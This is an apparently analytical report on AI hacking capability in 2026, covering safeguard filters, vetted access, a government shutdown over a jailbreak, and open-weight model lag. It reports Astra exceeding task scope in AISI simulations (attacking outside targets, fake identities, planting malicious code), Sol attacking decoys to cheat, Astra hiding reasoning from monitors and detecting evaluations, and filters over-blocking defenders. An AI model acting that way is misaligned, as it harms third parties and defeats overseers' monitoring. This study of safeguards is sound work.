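The criteria work best at the extremes. Most security work falls into the yellow category, and Jones and colleagues leave its boundaries to future discussions with policymakers, industry and AI developers. The red category also seems too strict for some ordinary work. Healthcare is red, so an agent would refuse to help a penetration tester hired by a clinic, just as it would refuse a thief. Jones and colleagues accept that an agent can't reliably verify permission, so somebody has to check it outside the conversation, as the companies' vetting programmes try to do. A rule about targets also does little to stop someone who builds an exploit on a private copy of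 a clinic's booking software before targeting any clinic.

### How Fable handles a flagged request

The November versions of Fable and Mythos are still the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. When Fable 5.2's filters flag a request as offensive security work, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers it.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flagged request switches the conversation from Fable to Opus. A notice explains the switch, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The filters check everything Fable reads, including files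 and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing about security.

The switch withholds the strongest model's skill from the user while still offering some help. Opus 4.8 is much easier to jailbreak than Fable, going by the 56.6% in Anthropic's test. But an attacker who ends up with Opus 4.8 could have chosen it from the start, so the switch gives them nothing extra.

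When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 in July, it published the four categories that its filters try to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit this work to known users |
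| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, investigating break-ins | Allow, with some mistakes |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking a "safety margin". Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so a wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models. Opus 5 and 5.5 have looser limits. According to Anthropic, they are allowed to scan source code for flaws but may pass exploit-building and penetration testing to Opus 4.8.

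The rule about finding flaws is sensible but hard to apply. It depends on what other models can do, so its threshold changes whenever a competitor or an open-weight developer releases a better model. Also, nobody knows before the search begins whether the code contains an easy flaw, a hard one or none.

### What the filters cost defenders

Soon after Fable 5 came out, security researchers complained about its filters. The French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* reported that simple tasks such as analysing code set them off, and that some critics considered this a reason not to use the model. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reported similar complaints from users about ordinary programming after the July relaunch.

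There are few good measurements of how often the filters are wrong. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. The Hacker News points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper limit on the total disruption but isn't a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users. If 2% of sessions involved security work and all of them triggered a switch, the overall figure could still be under 5% even though security professionals couldn't use the model for their work.

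An independent tester who publishes as seconds0 found that Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions (36%). The questions weren't specifically about security, and the test covered the filter at only one point in time, so the result can't be applied to security work or to later versions.

Anthropic's billing rules also imply that its security filters wrongly block requests more often than its filters for biology and some other areas. The company doesn't charge for security requests that it blocks before Fable starts to answer. It does charge for blocked requests in those other areas because, it says, its false-positive rates are lowest there.

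Anthropic has responded to the complaints by saying that it set the filters cautiously so it could release the model quickly, and would narrow them later. Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although Anthropic acknowledged that its filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer security requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably mistakes or unnecessary precautions, but a count of blocks can't confirm this, because a more lenient filter would also block less. Anthropic still tells people who use Fable 5.2 for security work to expect frequent switches.

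OpenAI has measured the effect of safeguards on defenders in a different way, by comparing Astra's results under two settings. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. With the looser settings for vetted defenders, it completed 92%, so the standard safeguards caused nearly all the failures in the first test. These blocks are deliberate, so they aren't false positives in the usual sense, but they still affect defenders. Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, and proof that a flaw is real helps them decide which to fix first.

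OpenAI said before the launch that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intends. Its researcher Fouad Matin told Axios that the same abilities could make attackers more effective if the company released them without safeguards.

That is a good reason to block exploit-building for unknown users, at least while few other models are as good at it. It is a weaker reason to interrupt someone who is reading logs after a break-in, since an attacker would gain little from that help. The restrictions also burden some users more than others, because a large security company can apply for vetted access, while a volunteer who maintains a small project may not know the programme exists.

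### When nobody asked for the attack

Checks on users' requests aren't enough to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no malicious user. Developers also need to stop models from going beyond their assigned tasks.

OpenAI now isolates its riskier research more strictly, so that a model that breaks out of one task shouldn't be able to reach the internet or the company's other networks. It now runs an entirely offline version of ExploitGym, the test involved in the July incident. Astra had to pass tests of whether it respects limits, and then a period of restricted use, before employees could use it widely as a coding agent.

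OpenAI also monitors Astra while it works. The monitor reads the model's actions and its **chain of thought**, the text in which it reasons before acting. Inside OpenAI, a serious alert pages staff who can stop the work. For customers, the system can pause or end a conversation automatically. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex can sometimes review what happened and let the task continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface stop. The monitor may also interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks.

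This monitoring has gaps. It runs alongside the agent rather than approving each action in advance, so it may step in only after a harmful action has happened. For some API requests, it can send a warning but can't pause the work. Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally hid misbehaviour from a monitor that saw only the reasoning. A monitor that also saw its actions caught every attack on the test's decoy targets. Subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work, is harder to recognise from actions alone.

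The best protection would be a model that doesn't try to exceed its limits. OpenAI tested for this with some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, adding decoys outside the assigned target that the model could attack to get the answer without solving the task. OpenAI reported that Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a later run on a slightly updated version, Sol's rate was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero. Astra solved the assigned task in 1.3% of cases, so it nearly always had to either cheat or fail.

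OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards and chose tasks likely to prompt cheating, so Sol's 56% is not an estimate of how often it misbehaves in normal use. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match the test, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks, so the improvement is some evidence that Astra learned a general lesson. But the test had only two kinds of decoy, and Astra did less well elsewhere. When it met a barrier such as an "access denied" message in simulated office work, it looked for a way around in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol, though the stakes were mostly low.

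### The UK institute's findings

AISI found worse behaviour when it gave Astra a different opportunity to cheat. In these simulations, Astra faced a difficult security challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to Astra's actions, so no real system was at risk. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some of these runs, it created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into open-source software that other people would use.

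In a group of runs that were more likely to produce such attacks, Astra always considered the scope of its task in its reasoning but still often exceeded it. It frequently requested permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number of attacks fell to two in 500 runs. This suggests that clear instructions are an effective safeguard that takes very little effort. They are not enough alone, because at that rate (0.4%), a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks would expect about 40 attacks.

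The zero in OpenAI's test and the 12% in AISI's can both be correct. Astra may have learned not to attack a test's own infrastructure without learning to avoid outside systems. Its reasoning also often mentioned a suspicion that AISI's environment was fake, which may have changed its behaviour. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it correctly identifies a simulation, AISI's result is less worrying. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this is the case, and notes that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

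The same doubt applies to Astra's good results, since a model may also behave better when a task looks like a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that about 41% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting, and 51% at the highest, included a statement that it was being evaluated. Apollo also had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

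## Limits on who may use the strongest models

A filter that can't tell a defender from a thief has to treat both the same way. A developer can partly avoid this problem with **vetted access**, which means releasing a model's stronger security abilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. A penetration tester hired by the clinic could then use the model's full skill on the booking software, while an anonymous user who typed the same request would get a refusal.

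Vetting also lets a developer release a model in stages, giving it to defenders first and to everyone else later or never. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this, on the theory that a few months' lead is enough for defenders to make important software safer.

### What the head start is for

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the company expected AI to improve so fast that other models would soon be able to build sophisticated exploits too, and that some of those models would be available to criminals. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, so that they could find flaws in critical software before attackers had anything as good.

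Finding the flaws early helps only if the fixes also arrive early. Suppose a model finds the mistake in the clinic's booking software on the first day of the head start, and people need 60 days to confirm it, report it and write a patch. Clinics then install the patch at the speed Moody's measured, with half of them done after 87 days. If attackers get an equal model L days after the defenders did, the share of clinics already protected is

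1 − 0.5^((L − 60)/87).

A head start of four months (122 days) protects 39% of the clinics, and one of seven months (213 days) protects 70%. If half the clinics installed the patch within 30 days instead of 87, a four-month head start would protect 76%. Faster patching would help slightly more than three extra months of secrecy would. The real percentages are probably lower, because defenders find many flaws late in the head start and maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November.

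The plan can also hurt people who don't install patches, since each patch shows attackers where a flaw was. In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attacks on known but unpatched flaws in widely used software would probably increase over the following months.

The reasoning also assumes that attackers can't find the same flaws without the model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the bugs that Mythos was finding. AISLE, a security firm that sells its own agents, claimed that they beat Mythos in several tests. Attackers didn't need a new model to find bugs like these, so early access gave defenders more of a chance to catch up than a lead.

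Rival developers can also shorten defenders' head start. Within a month of the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' lead was disappearing faster than expected. That was a little too pessimistic, because GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could refuse requests and close accounts, so attackers did not get unrestricted use of it. The lead ends more clearly when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

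### Who gets access, and to what

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview. Its partners in Project Glasswing used the model to search their own software and open-source code that many others depend on, and Anthropic gave them usage credits to help. Vetted users of Mythos 5 then got Fable 5's abilities without the filters that block security work. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access.

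OpenAI runs its own programmes for defenders, Trusted Access and Daybreak, and has made security versions of its models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. In June it made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and less likely to refuse requests, and Axios reported that the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI also loosens the safeguards on its general models for vetted defenders. Astra's standard safeguards block nearly all proof-of-concept exploits, so passing the vetting helps far more with this kind of work than moving to a newer model.

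Both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable security models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration can establish that a company exists and that an applicant works there. It is less useful for judging intentions, because a penetration tester with a legitimate job and contract can still attack targets the contract doesn't cover. Developers therefore need to monitor vetted accounts too, even though the work on them will usually look alarming.

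### The June shutdown

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

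The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. According to Anthropic, officials said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anyone who bypassed them could use the security skills that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users of Mythos 5.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow, unlocking those skills in only one instance, and that the company could get similar help from other public models such as GPT-5.5, which faced no such order. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing new. Anthropic does want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

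Outsiders can't fully judge who was right about the jailbreak, because the government published neither the order nor its evidence. But the reported reason for the order fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5, whose users already had Anthropic's permission to use the abilities that jailbreaking Fable 5 unlocks. The government may have had a separate worry about foreigners among the vetted users. American defenders lost Mythos 5, their strongest tool, because of a weakness in a product meant for the general public.

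The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department sends these letters fairly regularly, mostly about chips and chip-making equipment bound for particular Chinese customers.

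An order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. If Commerce did rely on its power over weapons of mass destruction, it isn't obvious how that power applied to a model whose filters had failed to block some security work. Just Security also found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The administration that issued the order had boasted of removing restrictions on AI, and in 2025 it had withdrawn its predecessor's AI export rule.

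Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic had wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national security policy. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed the company, saying it had spent months telling the public how dangerous its model was and should have expected a government to believe it.

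Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July, after more than two weeks, with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Users, vetted or not, had learned that a government could remove these models overnight. On 16 June, while access was suspended, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model. It was weaker than Mythos 5, but no government could withdraw it once the weights were public.

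### Who is left out, and who decides

Vetting suits organisations with a security department, a legal team and somebody with time to fill in the application. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may have none of these, even if thousands of companies depend on the project.

Defenders of restricted access can reply that volunteers can benefit from the model without using it themselves. The curl developers received a Mythos scan from someone with access, and later received reports from Anthropic's scanning service. Such scans report flaws to the people who can fix them, but outsiders decide which projects to scan and when. Maintainers also have many reports to answer, whereas with the model they could check each new piece of code before releasing it.

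Stolen accounts are a problem that grows with the number of users. Suppose 50 organisations each give access to 20 employees, and each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given month. The chance that attackers steal at least one account in a month is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and over five months it exceeds 99%. Including more small projects would raise the risk further, so a programme can't be both as open and as secure as its critics would like.

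Still, a stolen account is far less damaging than stolen or published weights. The thief has to run the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can see the activity, and loses access as soon as someone closes the account. The main danger is that the thief builds an exploit before then, because they would still have it after losing access.

Another objection is that Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the best tools, also have the power to decide which hospitals, banks and security firms get them. A firm they turn down may lose customers to a rival they accept. Government pressure can restrict access further. On 8 December Anthropic announced that no customer would be able to use Claude to help break encryption. Martin links the decision to reports that the National Security Agency wanted AI companies to limit this kind of research.

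Somebody has to decide who may use the strongest models. A developer's superior knowledge of its own model justifies giving it a role in that decision, but not the final word. A law could set the criteria, require reasons for a refusal and let applicants appeal, much as Anthropic wanted for government orders. Such a law would not require developers to publish their models.

Running a model oneself is the most complete way to escape this dependence. Vonk, a blogger who often recommends it, points out in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model on a person's own machine. AISI lists the same advantages, along with privacy and easier safety research. The shutdown in June made this argument much more persuasive to anyone outside the United States.

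Access is also unequal between countries. A US government order can leave a British or Kenyan hospital without a tool that its attackers may soon have. Ball found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would keep Britons from using American models.

Patches reduce this inequality for widely used software. If an American company finds a flaw in a popular browser, the update protects users in Nairobi as well as New York. But the programme's members might never check a booking system written for Kenyan clinics, and the people who maintain it can't use the strongest models to check it themselves. Foreign defenders will turn to whatever model they can get, and since June the best available ones have come from China.

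### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches in tests and counting the months between their releases. Its July 2026 estimate of four to seven months is based on GLM-5.2, which lagged less on short tasks than on simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on AISI's main network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model even then.

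The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached a similar result in its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's security skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, but that its general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from the previous December. GLM-5.2 had therefore come closer to the leading models in hacking than in most other areas. Some early coverage rated the model more highly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), for example, described its ability to act as an agent as equal to that of the newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

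Attackers who accept the lag also save money. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus and $6.12 with GLM. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

Later in July, the gap briefly looked wider. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published its weights. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. The difference in exploit-building was larger than these scores suggest. In the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never gained full control with any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American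 models did so with 20 on average.

On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, however, Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts. The first model to finish it was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 100 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Judged only by whether they could complete the attack, open-weight models were about three months behind. But Kimi K3 performed worse on average, reaching step 17 while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

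AISI had warned that its July estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Two soon did, at least in part. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. On another set of 100 exploitation tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

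Then came Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December AISI compared it with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better protection than the older ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the results for each:

| Network | What the model faced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company with antivirus software on every machine; the model starts inside | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 2 of 10 |
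| Doing Life Advanced | The same kind of company with patched machines; the model starts outside, with one vulnerable website to attack | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none, but got to step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | A network with no deliberate way in and no weakness that reviewers knew of | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

With so few attempts, either model could be somewhat better than the other. AISI's tests had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and they did not measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro builds exploits.

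Each successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. An attacker also pays for failed runs, and if those cost the same, each success cost about $140 on the first network and $420 on the second, both trivial sums for a criminal who expects a ransom.

These comparisons give fairly consistent lags:

| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
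| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI's older networks | Just under 7 months |
| Mythos Preview (April) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Anthropic's exploit tests | Just under 5 months |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October, weights in November) | AISI's new networks | 4.5 months, or 5 to the weights |

GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, but that doesn't make the two models equal at everything. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 long attack scenarios even once, though that was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Attackers could also combine models, using GLM-5.3 to build an exploit and Kimi K3.1 Pro to move through the network.

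Open-weight models, which their makers can't recall after release, can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays constant. If the length of security task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means that the best open-weight model can handle tasks about 35% to 55% as long as the best closed model can. If the longest tasks closed models can handle take an expert two hours, the open-weight model can handle around an hour of work. Once closed models reach 40 hours, an open-weight model with the same lag can do 14 to 22 hours of an expert's work.

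GPT-6 Astra has been available to some customers since September. If the lag between closed and open-weight models holds, an open-weight model should match Astra between January and April 2027. Britain's NCSC, which AISI cites, also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a powerful tool for defenders but acknowledged that it could be dangerous. The company trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. During that time, selected security partners could use it under supervision. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense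 as coding gains accelerate* adds that Z.ai limited the most sensitive functions to partners and verified users, an arrangement it called "trusted access".

Z.ai published the model's weights under a licence that allows almost any use. Any defender can therefore have the model, including the volunteers and foreign hospitals that American vetting tends to leave out. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says it could benefit companies that want a cheaper way to scan for flaws. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to search code for vulnerabilities.

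Two weeks is too short a head start for defenders. At Moody's median patching time of 87 days, only about a tenth of organisations would install a patch within two weeks, even if Z.ai's partners found the flaw and wrote the fix on the first day. Z.ai could still use the delay for its stated aim of checking the model for unexpected behaviour and improving its refusals, but a user who has the weights can remove the refusals.

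Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 with its safeguards intact. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards completely costs about $1,200, according to Vonk. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when customers see open-weight models as dangerous, so independent confirmation is needed.

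In September the American government's CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In July it had rated the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, "mixed" on safeguards and security. A joint test by CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. These results don't verify Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3, but they make weak safeguards on such a model unsurprising. AISI also notes that the filters, monitoring and bans that catch misuse of closed models all depend on controlling access, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

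Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had tried to deal with this by removing hacking data from its model's training before it released the weights. This is more promising than training a model to refuse, since a user can't unlock a skill the model never learned. But Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5 and refused none of AISI's tasks.

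It might have done even better without the change. But much of hacking is ordinary technical work, such as reading code, running commands and keeping track of a long plan. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes large gains in these general skills. A developer would have trouble removing them without ruining the model for programmers.

More than a month after the open release of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. He argues that this weakens the case for banning open models (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is a fair challenge to people who predicted immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators rarely know which model an attacker used. When an attacker runs the model privately, no company has a record of the conversation.

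### What restriction still achieves

Once criminals can download a model as good as Mythos 5, restricting Mythos 5 no longer keeps that level of skill from them. The restriction may still make attacks less convenient, because running a large model takes a lot of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to what Moonshot calls the "3T class", meaning roughly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would need about 160 gigabytes, which an expensive workstation can hold.

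Attackers who lack the hardware can rent computers or pay a hosting company. AISI's $42 runs used a paid online service. A host can watch for misuse, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't. The need for hardware therefore mostly hinders people with little money or patience. There may be many of them, but they are probably not the most dangerous attackers.

Some people think the private use of open-weight models was always the bigger problem. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes an attacker who manages teams of hacking agents and checks on them only occasionally. Criminals could already do something similar with Claude, but Anthropic could discover it and publish a report, as it did with the first AI-run espionage campaign it found. Nobody could do the same for a model running on the attacker's own computers.

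An access rule can hurt defenders once an equally capable model is available for download. A thief using Kimi K3.1 Pro meets no refusals, while a clinic's new administrator who asks Fable to test the booking site gets an answer from a weaker model. Developers could respond by relaxing their limits as open-weight models improve. Anthropic already allows some searches for flaws that other tools can find, and OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, although Axios did not link the two events.

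How far to relax the limits depends on how well the open model does the work, and one success isn't enough to judge that. Kimi K3 finished AISI's 32-step attack once in July, but leading closed models did so in six or seven attempts out of ten. Opening those models to everyone because an open-weight model had also finished the attack would have let attackers succeed much more often. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 have similar success rates, so the case for opening access is much stronger, at least for attacks on small networks. It remains weak for exploit-building because Kimi K3.1 Pro hasn't been tested on it.

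Restricting access is most useful for skills that no open-weight model has yet. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 never broke in. A network that has passed a security review and has no known weakness is therefore still safe, as far as these tests can show, from the models anyone can download, but not from the best closed ones. Vetting the users of those closed models limits who has this ability for a few months.

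A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends preparing for a world in which everybody has a model like Mythos 5 by focusing less on guardrails and export bans and more on tightening security in government and business. The events of the autumn support the prediction that such models will spread, though not everybody has one yet.

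But a restriction that is certain to fail eventually can still be useful if defenders fix weaknesses before it does. The same organisations could use Astra now to search for the weaknesses that an open-weight model will be able to find in spring 2027. Organisations that take three months to install a patch would need to have the fixes by about the new year.
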